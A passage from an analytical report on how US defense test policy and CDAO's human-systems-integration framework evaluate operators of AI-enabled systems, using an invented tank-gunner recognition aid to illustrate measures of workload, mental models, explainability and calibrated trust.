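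The manual's wording is most naturally read as excluding the gunner, because the accuracy provision also tells testers to measure how quickly the system responds "to user or other relevant inputs", which treats the user as separate from the system. A broader reading might be possible, since the provision on tasks includes the human in the system.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), another binding document published on the same day, makes up for most of this. It governs the content of test strategies, and its measures of suitability include "user workload, system usability, situational awareness, capacity for responsible use, and user trust". The AI manual's provisions apply in addition to those measures, so a tester of the recognition aid must plan to evaluate the gunner's workload as well as the software's capacity. The odd definition looks more like a drafting error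 than a decision to ignore operators, but it could still mislead a small program whose engineers read only the manual with AI in its title.

### No pass mark, number of crews or comparison

The AI manual sets no minimum for any of the eight matters, so a tester could collect data on all of them and still not know whether the aid had passed. It does not specify how many false labels a gunner must catch, or how quickly. It also sets no minimum for the software, and describes developers repeating the training until the model reaches "the required performance metrics", which come from the program's own requirements.

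The manual also doesn't specify how many operators to test. Vigilance varies between gunners, so showing a hundred false labels to one gunner gives a poor estimate of the regiment's vigilance, although it measures that gunner's well. Showing ten labels to each of ten gunners would reveal more about the people who will use the aid, but it would take longer to arrange.

Testers also don't have to test the same task without the AI. The gunner and the aid together identify 88 vehicles in 100. The aid helps if the same crews identify 84 with the ordinary sight, but it makes them worse if they identify 92. Testing under all eight provisions might not reveal this, since gunners could like the aid, understand it and catch many of its errors while still doing better without it. Manual 5000.100 requires a test strategy to provide a "comparison to any related legacy systems", but as part of the description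 of the system and its capabilities. A written account of what the new sight adds would meet this requirement, even if no crew used the old sight in a trial.

The department's newer policy makes this omission harder to defend. A January 2026 strategy directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition, the type of software the gunner's aid belongs to. Testers will struggle to establish the AI's effect unless they know how the mission goes without it. Old records may be enough for some systems, but crews, terrain and targets vary so much that a gunnery program would do better to run its own comparison.

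Test agencies must also define criteria for whether an operational test is adequate. The AI manual gives two examples, both about datasets. The first is how much the test data differ from the training data. The second is whether the test data contain the combinations of conditions found in the field, such as a partly hidden vehicle at dusk in rain. The examples are not exhaustive, so testers may add criteria for the number of crews, their experience or the variety of errors they face. But examples influence which criteria busy testers write down, and a program could meet both of these with 100,000 well-chosen images and a single crew.

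### What the other rules require programs to put in writing

Some of the missing numbers should appear in a program's own documents. Manual 5000.100 requires every test strategy to include an "integrated decision support key", a chart that links each program decision to the data it needs. The key must identify the measures and "evaluation criteria" that the system has to meet before the program moves to its next decision. Since user workload, usability and trust are suitability measures, a strict reading would have the makers of the aid set a criterion for each. But the manual requires only "relevant" measures and criteria, so the makers could argue that some of the three don't need one. For rapid prototyping programs, the manual gives safety, interoperability, reliability and survivability as examples of what the criteria should measure, and does not mention usability or workload.

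The strategy also has to describe each test event in enough detail to justify its scope. It must state whether operators will be present, the event's length or number of runs, the sample size and, "where appropriate", the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A resources section lists the units and operators required, with their size, location and type, and the training they need. The makers of the aid can choose how many crews to use, but they have to record the number so that reviewers can question it.

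Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 also requires testers to determine effectiveness and suitability with "scientific rigor", which it defines to include unbiased design and "a predetermined level of confidence". A tester who decided that two crews were enough only after seeing good results from them would not meet this standard. Testers should also report enough detail for others to reproduce the test.

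The same instruction requires the working group that plans the tests to include system users as well as "human systems integration and behavioral analysts". Before it writes the strategy, the group helps to develop the system's requirements and confirms that they are measurable and testable. That is probably the best time for a gunner or a human-factors specialist to insist on a minimum catch rate for false labels, because developers can still design for it. But including users in the planning group may not provide steady feedback from the field. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the department revise its policies to require ongoing input from end users. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

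For "operational performance criteria or requirements", Manual 5000.100 refers programs to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the services used to define what a new system must do. A different process replaced it in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's log of policy changes. Programs must still put evaluation criteria in the test strategy, but they now have to look elsewhere for some of the numbers.

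For systems on the Oversight List, the operational test office, which is outside the program, must approve the test strategy and the plan for each operational test before testing can begin. It could refuse a plan that tests the recognition aid with only one crew. For other systems, the official who decides whether the program proceeds approves the strategy. This official may be just as demanding, but also has to answer for delays. A sight upgrade might be too small for the list on its own, although the operational test office can add any "militarily significant change to an existing system".

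Under Instruction 5000.98, a test is not complete if testers lose or fail to gather data that the approved plan requires, unless the operational test office waives the requirement. If the plan for the aid requires video of each gunner's reaction to false labels and the turret camera fails, the crews may have to go back to the range. If the plan never mentioned those reactions, testers can finish on time without recording them and still comply with this rule. Most of the protection for operators thus depends on what the program writes into its plan and how carefully a reviewer reads it. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that staff cuts have reduced the operational test office's capacity for that work, and that weapons have reached troops with undocumented shortfalls as a result.

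### The case for leaving the numbers to each program

Directive 3000.09 is justified in not setting a single number, because weapons vary so much. The AI manual has to serve an even wider range of systems, with models from simple statistical ones to deep learning, on every acquisition route. According to GAO, the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

A standard number of trials would work no better than a standard pass mark, because the right number depends on the size of the effect testers hope to find. Suppose crews identify 84 percent of vehicles without the aid and 88 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, testers need about 1,200 sightings with the aid and 1,200 without it, assuming the sightings are independent. If the aid instead raises the rate from 78 to 88 percent, about 220 of each are enough.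 Testers would often miss the smaller improvement if the manual required only 220 of each, and would waste range time on the larger one if it required 1,200.

The science of measuring human-machine teams is also unsettled. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, warns that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) observed that experts had discussed testing algorithms extensively but had discussed testing human-machine teams much less. A pass mark fixed in a binding manual in 2024 would have had little evidence behind it, and contractors would have designed to it anyway. The think tank CNAS (2025) favored revising metrics as a program goes on, because technical measures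 may not correlate directly with operational performance. Metrics are easier to revise in a program's own strategy than in a department-wide manual.

As with the directive, none of this explains why a program may test without stating its own pass mark for the human-machine team. One added sentence could require every human-machine teaming strategy to state the minimum acceptable result, the number of crews and the comparison without the AI, or to explain any omission. The makers of the recognition aid would still choose the values and could change them as they learned more. The manual already takes this approach with the software, requiring every test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall but letting the program set the required scores.

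## The human factors in the Chief Digital and AI Office's framework

The AI manual requires testers to evaluate usability, confidence and human-machine teaming but gives them no instruments for doing so. CDAO had published some instruments eight months earlier, in its April 2024 framework, *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities*. The framework covers thirteen concepts that affect how well people can use a system containing AI. For each concept, CDAO recommends what a test strategy should commit to and suggests measures.

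The framework states that it is not binding, but a measure from it can become compulsory for a single program. If the makers of the recognition aid write a memory test for gunners into their operational test plan and the plan is approved, testers have to collect the results. CDAO seems to have wanted its advice to become binding in some way like this, since its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), slides from two months before the framework, includes the aim of "implementing best practices as policy".

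The framework is intended for working testers who may know little about AI. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described the planned frameworks as guidance that would let non-experts write reasonable first drafts of test plans for very complex systems. Testers still needed that help 17 months after the framework appeared, when Singh and Szajnfarber observed in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testing had focused on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected its integration with operators.

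### Thirteen concepts in the order of a decision

CDAO sorts the concepts using the "OODA loop", Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. The Department of Defense (2025) summarized the framework in its February guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Seven concepts concern the operator's need to understand the surroundings and the system (observe and orient), three concern the decision whether to use the system (decide), and three concern directing and monitoring it (act). For the gunner, "decide" refers only to deciding whether to rely on the label, which comes before any decision to fire.

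In the table, the commitments are CDAO's, and the last column applies them to the recognition aid.

| Phase | Concept | What the test strategy should commit to | A measure for the recognition aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental model: the operator's working understanding of how the system behaves | Assess what the model contains and how well it predicts the system's behavior | Gunners predict the next label |
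| | Boundary awareness: knowledge of the system's limits | Evaluate operators' knowledge of those limits | Written test on smoke, range and unfamiliar vehicles |
| | Situational awareness: understanding of what is going on around the operator | Use measures beyond self-report, if the program will fund them | Memory probes in a simulator |
| | Information quality (objectivity): accuracy and stated uncertainty | Compare both with operators' needs across conditions | Check that labels marked 80 percent certain are right 80 percent of the time |
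| | Information quality (utility): usefulness for the task | Test it in both developmental and operational testing | Compare crews' results with and without labels |
| | Information quality (interpretability): ease of understanding | Measure it in operational testing, during realistic spikes in workload | Count misread labels while the intercom is busy |
| | Explainable AI: the reasons for an output, in a form operators can understand | State the definition in use and measure the effect on decisions and the mission | Compare decisions with and without explanations |
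| Decide | Trust and reliance: belief that the system is dependable, and use of it when something is at stake | Measure trust across conditions and compare reliance with performance | Compare how often gunners accept right and wrong labels |
| | Emergence: behavior that arises when people and machines interact | Fund free-play testing and follow up what appears | Observers log habits nobody planned |
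| | Workload: the demands on the operator | Measure it in normal and, within safety limits, abnormal conditions | NASA Task Load Index and missed radio calls |
| Act | Function allocation: who or what does each task | Require the program to submit its allocation for evaluation | Compare the written allocation with video of crews |
| | Usability: the tool's fitness for the task | Evaluate each subsystem in developmental testing and the whole in operational testing | System Usability Scale and timed tasks |
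| | Training quality: how well the course prepares users | Assess it on representative operators | Test ordinary gunners after the standard course |

The concepts overlap. If a label reads "vehicle" when the gunner needs to know whether the object is a tank, the information lacks utility and the aid is less usable. Testers do not have to decide which concept the fault falls under, as long as the strategy includes a test that would find it.

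### What the gunner knows about the aid

CDAO illustrates mental models with the example of a classifier, software that sorts inputs into fixed categories. The classifier always returns its best guess, but its operator believes it can return "I don't know".

Suppose the recognition aid works this way and has three categories: tank, truck and car. It scores each category, with the scores adding up to 1, and displays the one with the highest score. A farm tractor fits none of the categories, but the aid might score it 0.45 for tank, 0.35 for truck and 0.20 for car, and the gunner would see "tank". A gunner who expects a blank when the software fails to recognize a vehicle will think it has recognized this one.

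This false belief alone can make the gunner badly overestimate how reliable the labels are. Suppose 80 of 100 vehicles belong to the three categories, and the aid labels 76 of those 80 correctly (95 percent) but mislabels the other 20. The gunner expects the aid to label only vehicles in the three categories, and so expects about one label in 20 to be wrong. But 24 of the 100 labels are wrong, nearly one in four.

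On a range with only familiar tanks and trucks, the gunner's false belief would do no harm and the tester wouldn't notice it. This is a good reason for CDAO's advice to assess both what a mental model contains and how well it predicts. A tester can uncover the belief by asking, "What does the aid display when it doesn't recognize a vehicle?" Showing gunners a tractor and asking them to predict the label tests whether the belief affects what they expect in practice. The two results can differ, because one gunner may have memorized the right answer from the handbook and still expect a blank under pressure, while another may predict well from experience but be unable to explain why.

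The program could correct the belief in training or change the software to match it. If the aid showed a label only when the top score reached 0.5, the tractor would get none. But a tank in smoke, with a top score of 0.48, would lose its label too. Gunners would then need to learn that a missing label may mean either an unfamiliar vehicle or a poor view of a familiar one, and testers would have to check that new mental model too.

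Boundary awareness is knowledge of where the system stops working well. A gunner who knows that the aid is poor in smoke, but not whether it then drops its labels or shows wrong ones, knows the boundary but has an incomplete mental model. Another gunner may understand that the aid always guesses but not know that the developer left tractors out of the training data. A written test can show whether gunners know the limits that the program has already found, but not whether they would recognize a limit nobody has found yet. Its accuracy is also limited by the developer's own account of where the software fails.

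Both kinds of knowledge concern the system, and a gunner can learn them in a classroom. Situational awareness concerns the world at a given moment, and human-factors specialists usually divide it into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A gunner who knows that smoke degrades the aid has boundary awareness, but needs situational awareness to notice that smoke is now drifting across the left of the sight. Knowing which label to doubt, and when, requires both kinds of awareness.

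### Actual and perceived awareness

Asking gunners how well they understood the situation measures their perceived awareness. People can't report what they failed to notice, so a gunner who missed two vehicles may honestly give a high rating. To measure actual awareness, a tester blanks the screen during a simulated engagement, asks about each vehicle's position, heading and threat, and scores the answers against the simulator's record.

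These memory probes disturb the action by stopping it, and gunners who expect another stop may start memorizing positions instead of fighting. Some information also fades within seconds, so a gunner may use a fact properly and then fail to recall it. Asking short questions during the engagement avoids blanking the screen but adds to the gunner's workload.

The self-rating is still useful alongside the probe because operators' confidence affects what they do. If two gunners each place three of five vehicles correctly, the one who knows the picture is incomplete will probably look again, but the one who is sure of it may fire.

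CDAO wants strategies to use measures of situational awareness "beyond self-report", but adds that a strategy should not commit to them unless the program will provide adequate resources. This caution is reasonable, because promising such measures without the necessary simulator or analyst would falsely reassure reviewers. But it also lets a program avoid the measures by never budgeting for them. Reviewers could address this by asking programs that omit the measures to say so and to state what they cannot claim about their operators as a result. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense similarly advises that test plans identify special tools, such as person-in-the-loop simulations, as early as possible.

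### Explanation, transparency and traceability

"Explainable", "transparent" and "traceable" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A transparent system lets people see what it is doing, for example by showing the gunner that the camera feed is live and the software is running. A traceable system leaves records that let an engineer work out which software version produced a label and which images the developer trained it on. CDAO reserves the term "explainable AI" for systems that give operators the causal reasons for an output in a form they can understand. For example, the aid might highlight the part of the picture that led to the label "tank".

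Explainability has many definitions, so CDAO asks testers to state which one they are using and then measure how the explanations affect decisions and mission performance. CDAO acknowledges that no off-the-shelf measure exists, so testers have to build their own. Asking gunners whether they liked the explanations would be the easiest method and probably the worst, because an explanation can be convincing even when the label is wrong.

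In the invented figures for the recognition aid, the gunner and the aid together identify 88 of 100 vehicles correctly without explanations. Suppose highlighting makes gunners more willing to accept labels, right or wrong. They now read 90 of the 95 correct labels properly, up from 85, but catch only one of the five errors, down from three. The total rises to 91, which a program could report as an improvement. But gunners now accept four false labels instead of two, and some of those may lead to shots at the wrong vehicle. The tester therefore has to report errors on correct labels separately from errors on false ones.

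An explanation can also be false. The highlight might fall on a vehicle's long barrel when the software was responding to the mud around the tracks. One way developers can check, without a gunner, is to mask the highlighted area and run the image again. If the label and its score stay the same, the barrel was probably not the reason. Only a trial with gunners will show whether a sound explanation helps them in the time available.

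### Workload and emergent behavior

CDAO uses "workload" in the human-factors sense and asks testers to measure it in normal operation and when something goes wrong. The aid may reduce the gunner's workload when it works well but raise it sharply if it freezes during an engagement.

The most familiar instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Users rate each from 0 to 100, with high scores meaning a heavier load or, on the performance scale, a worse result. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a user chooses a scale becomes its weight.

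| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

For this imaginary gunner, the weighted score is 1,100 divided by 15, or about 73. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here is about 58. Both are valid, but a program that chose between them after seeing the results could make the same gunner look busy or comfortable, so the strategy should name the version in advance. The index also has no natural cutoff for excessive workload, so a score is most useful when compared with the same gunner's score on the old sight.

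A rating also depends on how willing the gunner is to admit to struggling. Testers can add a behavioral measure by giving gunners a second task, such as answering routine radio calls, and counting the calls they miss. If gunners miss more calls with the aid but their ratings don't change, the ratings probably understate their workload.

CDAO marks one established alternative, the Bedford scale, as not recommended. The pilot answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload was tolerable, to arrive at a single score from 1 to 10 based largely on spare capacity. The scale is quick to use, but one number does not show whether time pressure or frustration caused a poor score. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reprinted the scale late that year in an article on AI and pilot intervention, so program staff may well see it without CDAO's warning.

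**Emergence.** Behavior is emergent when it arises from the interaction of people and machines and nobody could easily have predicted it by studying each alone. Suppose two vehicles carry the same recognition aid and watch the same truck. Both aids label it a tank, and both gunners report a tank. The platoon leader treats the second report as confirmation and becomes more confident in the mistake, even though each aid and each gunner has behaved as before. If each aid errs one time in 20 and the errors are independent, both will be wrong about one time in 400. With identical software and nearly the same view, both could be wrong almost one time in 20.

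CDAO says that no off-the-shelf measure exists for emergence, and it is hard to see how one could. Testers can count false labels because they know beforehand what a false label is. With emergence, they must first notice that something new has happened, so CDAO recommends funding exercises in which participants can act freely. Once observers have spotted the false confirmations, they can design an ordinary test that plants errors and counts how often the platoon leader asks for an independent look.

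### Function allocation and usability

A function allocation assigns each task to the machine or to people. CDAO advises testers to require one from every program as part of its assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for its intended use. For the recognition aid, the software finds and labels vehicles, the gunner confirms what they are, the commander decides whether to engage, and the gunner fires. The allocation should also cover failures. It should specify who must notice a frozen picture and decide to switch the aid off, because these tasks may not get done if they are assigned only to "the crew".

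Testers can check each entry in the allocation document by asking whether the person has the information, time and training for the task. They can then compare the document with what crews do. If video shows gunners confirming labels faster than they could have examined the vehicle, the software is in effect confirming its own labels, even if the document assigns that task to the gunners. The program could give gunners more time or a better view, or it could acknowledge that the software identifies the targets and test it to that standard. When a munition selects its own targets, the machine performs almost every task during the attack. The Department of Defense notes in its summary that people still give such a system its initial orders and may need to stop it, so testers should assess whether its actions match the operator's intent.

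CDAO defines usability as a tool's fitness for a task and divides it into utility and ease of use. Interface design is only one influence on it. The aid could have crisp boxes, large type and a single well-placed switch and still have poor usability if its labels arrived after the gunner had already identified the vehicle by eye. If the aid reliably found hidden tanks but had an ugly display, the program could fix the display more cheaply than it could fix late labels.

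The System Usability Scale has users rate ten statements, half favorable and half unfavorable, from 1 to 5. A formula converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The score measures *perceived* usability, not the percentage of tasks completed, so testers also need to time tasks and count errors. NASA's *Development and Validation of the NASA Modified System Usability Scale (NMSUS)* describes the original scale as well validated and widely accepted, but reports that astronauts repeatedly doubted its face validity, which is whether the questions seem relevant to the people answering them. Military testers could meet the same reaction. For example, one statement is about whether the user would like to use the system frequently, which is a poor fit for a switch that stops a runaway gun.

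An aid can also score well overall and still have one dangerous control. CDAO sensibly addresses this by advising testers to look at subsystems during developmental testing and at the whole system during operational testing. Engineers can still move a switch during developmental testing, but only operational testing shows whether the gunner can find it while using the radio and the ordinary sight.

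### Linking behavior, surveys and interviews

CDAO recommends triangulation, which combines three kinds of evidence. Testers record what operators do, survey them with standard questions and interview them about their reasons. For each operator, they link all three to one another and to the mission's outcome.

Logs, surveys and interviews can each mislead on their own. A log may show that a gunner rejected a false label, but not whether the gunner spotted the error or had stopped reading labels. A survey might reveal low trust in the aid, but not whether the distrust was deserved. In an interview, the gunner can describe noticing that the "barrel" was a ladder, which no log would contain. But people reconstruct their reasons afterwards, often in ways that flatter them, and a young soldier may be reluctant to criticize the Army's new equipment in front of an officer.

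Suppose a program reports an average workload score of 50 and finds that gunners catch 60 percent of false labels. These averages fit two quite different situations:

| | Gunners with a workload score of 20 | Gunners with a workload score of 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels caught, first case | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| False labels caught, second case | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Half the gunners are busy and half have little to do. If the busy gunners miss errors, the program might simplify the display. If the gunners with little to do miss them, perhaps because they have stopped paying attention, a simpler display could make matters worse. The second case fits CDAO's warning that people often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks. A tester who collected the surveys anonymously and the logs separately could not tell the two cases apart.

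Linking gunners' answers to their performance does not prove what caused their mistakes. The busy gunners may have faced harder scenarios, which would explain both their workload and their mistakes. Rotating every gunner through the same scenarios helps, and interviews may suggest which explanation to test next. Testers also need the aid to log what it displayed and when, so that they can match each answer to the label that prompted it. Soldiers may speak less freely when a record connects their answers to their performance, so testers should replace names with code numbers and keep the key that matches them away from the chain of command.

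Most of the thirteen concepts describe one person dealing with one system, but the gunner works with a commander. The gunner may know that a label is doubtful and the commander may know that friendly trucks are nearby, but the crew will still make a mistake if neither tells the other. The Department of Defense's guidebook refers test planners to a separate set of measures by Wilkins and colleagues, which covers interactions across the whole human-machine team. A program with a crewed vehicle would benefit from taking its communication measures from that set.

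### CDAO's other three frameworks

CDAO published its framework on people alongside three others, on AI models, systems integration and operational testing. It announced all four in May 2024, calling them a first step and promising more detailed guidebooks and "codebooks" (CDAO, 2024). The four areas overlap, and a problem in any of them could lead the recognition aid's crew to take a wrong shot.

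The model framework covers the software and its data. It calls for developers to document where the data came from, how they prepared it and how they measured performance, and it recommends checking bias and robustness as well as correctness. One of its methods, metamorphic testing, examines how outputs change when inputs do. For example, a tester might slightly darken a picture of a truck, which should not change the label. This method finds faults even when nobody has recorded the correct label for each image.

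Systems integration begins once the model has passed its tests alone and engineers connect it to the vehicle. The framework's five core activities test functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. The aid could score well on a desktop computer and then lag in the turret because it shares a processor with the gun's stabilizer. CDAO recommends adding components a few at a time and testing after each addition, which makes such a fault easier to trace.

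The operational framework covers any testing under realistic mission conditions, at any stage of a program. It covers much more than the formal events in Instruction 5000.98 because CDAO wants realistic testing to start early. The framework identifies five problems that AI makes worse: finding enough test resources, generalizing from the test to the field, working out what causes good or bad performance, detecting new threats, and tracking performance as it drifts over time. According to the Department of Defense, CDAO calls current methods for the third problem insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict how a system will perform elsewhere. If that assumption fails for the software alone, it must fail at least as badly for the software with a gunner, whose performance varies for other reasons.

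Testing can be missed when a topic appears in more than one framework. Explainability is in both the model framework and the human one, and a model team that produces highlighted images for its own engineers may believe it has covered explainability, even though no gunner has seen the images. The integration framework describes emergence as an unexpected interaction among components, while the human framework says it can come from any participant. A strategy should specify which team tests each version of these topics.

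CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, an undated page of resources for organizations adopting AI, links to all four frameworks. It also lists six self-assessment questions on metrics, component and integration testing, monitoring, retiring systems, feedback and documentation. None mentions operators, so a manager could answer yes to all six about the recognition aid before any gunner had tried it.

### Whether the measures make the ethical principles testable

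In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are too general to test directly. CDAO's framework presents its human-factors measures as evidence of whether a system meets them. In August 2022 CDAO also listed a separate framework on "Responsible AI T&E", but none of the four frameworks it announced in 2024 has that title. Testers who want to measure the principles therefore have to find much of what they need in the human-system integration framework.

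The approach works best for the governable principle, which calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A trial with a frozen picture gives direct evidence of this ability if testers also record whether gunners switch the aid off without help. The principle sets no time limit, but a program can base one on the length of a typical engagement.

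Human-factors tests can assess only part of traceability. Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and tests of mental models and boundary awareness provide direct evidence about one group of them. The principle also covers auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but testing gunners cannot show whether the developer kept proper records. Assessing reliability also requires the operational framework, because reliability concerns safety and effectiveness throughout a system's defined uses. Equity depends mainly on the data and the model. Human-factors tests can help, for instance by finding that color-blind gunners misread the labels, but they cannot show whether the software's own errors are unfairly distributed.

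The responsible principle requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which the measures can only partly test. Gunners who don't understand the aid, lack awareness of the battlefield or are overloaded are unlikely to judge well, so a failed test is strong evidence that the principle is at risk. A passed test is weaker evidence that the principle is being met, because gunners who understand the aid, see the smoke and have time to spare could still fire at a doubtful target if their unit rewards speed.

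A program could get closer to a standard for "appropriate" by presenting crews with doubtful targets and having experienced commanders and military lawyers assess the crews' decisions without knowing the outcomes. If the assessors largely agreed, the program could use their verdicts as a standard. If they did not, the program would at least know that "appropriate" had no settled meaning for its weapon, and could ask its superiors to choose one.

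The Department of Defense guidebook overstates how much scrutiny of this evidence the rules guarantee. It says that reviews for compliance with Directive 3000.09, before development and before fielding, are mandatory for all programs with AI, but the directive requires them only for certain autonomous weapons. The makers of the recognition aid may still have to satisfy officials at ordinary milestones and before operational testing. According to the guidebook, reviewers at that last point should ask whether users understand how the system works and what it is for, and whether they can readily detect and stop unintended behavior. The makers could answer both questions with results from CDAO's measures.

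## Testing whether operators rely on the system when they should

A gunner who can read the recognition aid's labels and knows its limits still has to decide which labels to act on. To study that decision, testers have to distinguish trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is the gunner's belief that the aid is good enough to take a risk on what it displays. Reliance is an act, such as firing on a vehicle because the aid labeled it a tank. Trustworthiness is a property of the aid, namely whether it does its job dependably, regardless of what the gunner thinks of it.

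*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), a study for the operational test office, notes that people sometimes rely on machines they don't trust, for example because they are bored with a task or can't manage it alone. A gunner with 12 vehicles in the sight may accept an aid's labels because that is too many vehicles to identify alone. Another gunner may trust the aid but hardly use it, because the commander prefers to identify vehicles by eye. Both can happen whether the aid is good or bad, so testers can learn little from a high trust rating about the aid or how the crew uses it.

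### Why the guidance does not simply ask for more trust

Of the four frameworks CDAO announced, the one on people aims for calibrated trust, which leads operators to rely on a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. This goal differs from the one in CDAO's announcement, which described all four frameworks as "aimed at building trust" in AI-enabled systems. The foreword to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, also lists calibrated trust among the areas that programs should test to avoid costly rework.

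A program can raise trust without improving the aid. For example, an easy demonstration on open ground might lead gunners to believe more of the aid's labels, including the wrong ones. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from the Army's aeromedical laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) write that operators who trust automation too much stop watching it closely, while those who trust it too little leave it off or add to their own workload by constantly checking a machine that is working properly.

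Engineers can't simply build the right amount of trust into the aid, either. The Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy* quotes an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) report that calls it "simply wrong" to think they can and argues that each important kind of trust takes deliberate action beyond design and testing. For the recognition aid, that action might include a training day on which gunners watch it fail. The IDA report also objects to treating trust as one thing. A gunner may trust the aid to find vehicles but not to name them, and one question about "the system" wouldn't separate the two beliefs.

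An overall score can also hide differences between places. Suppose the aid labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly on open ground but only 60 of 100 in forest, and a gunner meets equal numbers in each. About 78 percent of the labels are right overall. A gunner who expects 78 percent accuracy in both places would look perfectly calibrated on a single overall question, but would doubt too many good labels in the open and believe too many bad ones in the forest. Testers therefore need to ask about trust separately for each condition in which the aid's accuracy changes.

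Whether the aid "performs well" enough for a crew to rely on it depends on its accuracy, the decision at hand, and how well the crew could do without it. If smoke leaves a crew able to identify only 50 vehicles in 100, labels that are right 60 times in 100 could still help. A crew with friendly trucks nearby has more reason to spend a few seconds on a second look than a crew in an area where every vehicle belongs to the enemy.

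### Two crews in a forest

In another invented example, two crews in the forest each see 100 of the aid's labels, 60 right and 40 wrong. Each crew accepts 65.

| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 60 | 39 | 57 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 40 | 26 | 8 |
| All labels accepted | 65 | 65 |
| Share of accepted labels that are right | 60% | 88% |

Testers have to record acceptance separately for right and wrong labels, so they also need to know what each vehicle really was. A tester who compared only the acceptance rate, 65 percent for both crews, with the aid's accuracy, 60 percent, would probably pass both. But the first crew accepts right and wrong labels at the same rate, so it would have done equally well by choosing labels at random. It accepts 26 errors, while the second crew accepts 8. A crew that accepted 60 labels at random would match the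 aid's accuracy exactly but still accept about 24 errors.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can summarize the two rates. Testers convert each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve, then subtract the position for wrong labels from the position for right ones. The result, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a crew tells right labels from wrong ones. It is 0 for the first crew and about 2.5 for the second. The average of the two positions, with its sign reversed, measures a crew's general leaning toward accepting or rejecting labels. It is about −0.4 for both crews, which indicates a mild leaning toward acceptance.

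This matters when the program chooses a remedy. Telling the first crew to be more suspicious would make it accept fewer errors, but it would reject correct labels at the same rate as wrong ones, because it cannot tell which labels are wrong. Training on typical forest errors might help. So might a display of the software's uncertainty, provided the uncertainty is higher when the label is wrong.

The second crew's gunner may not be relying on the aid at all. A gunner who identifies each vehicle by eye and accepts the label when it agrees would also accept most right labels and few wrong ones. To find out, testers can have gunners identify each vehicle before seeing the label, then show it and let them change their answer. The cases where the first answer and the label disagree are the informative ones. If a gunner switches to the label in 15 of 20 disagreements where the label is right, and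 in 3 of 10 where it is wrong, the aid has corrected 15 identifications and spoiled at most 3. Answering twice takes time and may make gunners think harder about each vehicle than they would in battle, so the method suits a simulator better than a range.

### Giving crews a real choice

Tests usually require crews to use the system, which CDAO's framework identifies as a basic obstacle to measuring reliance. The requirement is sensible because a crew that switches the aid off produces no data about it. But a gunner ordered to use the aid can show only what happens when gunners use it. In the field, the same gunner might switch it off after one bad week, or leave it on in the forest out of habit.

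Porter and Fealing built a game in which participants could choose whether to rely on a software assistant named Helper. The participants, recruited online, sorted pictures of live cartridges, which soldiers needed, from empty casings, which belonged in a warehouse. Helper sorted correctly 90 percent of the time for about half of the participants and 60 percent for the rest. In the first phase, the game showed where Helper would send each unseen object. Participants could accept that choice by doing nothing, or press the space bar, wait a second and sort the object themselves. The delay gave them a reason to accept help, because without it anyone who could tell a cartridge from a casing might as well have sorted everything by hand.

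In the second phase, participants decided before each block of four objects whether they or Helper would sort the whole block. The penalty for an error varied by block, from 1 point to 100. This resembles a crew deciding before an engagement whether to switch the aid on, knowing roughly how bad a mistake would be, whereas the first phase resembles a gunner accepting or overruling labels one at a time.

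Ranes and colleagues gave a similar freedom to 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, an aviator handled system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management at the same time on a computer. The aviators could turn on automation for any of the four tasks, either unprompted, which the researchers called delegation, or after an on-screen prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which the researchers called compliance. "Reliance" meant the total time the automation was on. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

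A program could adapt these designs to a gunnery range by giving each crew the ordinary sight, the aid and a switch to turn the aid on or off, and scoring the crew only on mission results. Testers would log when the aid was on. To measure the aid's effect, they would also need separate runs in which they assign the aid at random, because crews who can choose may switch it off when the targets are hardest, which would make the aid look better than it is. If the randomized runs show that the aid improves results on open ground and worsens them in forest, well-calibrated crews who can choose should mostly leave it on in the open and turn it off in forest.

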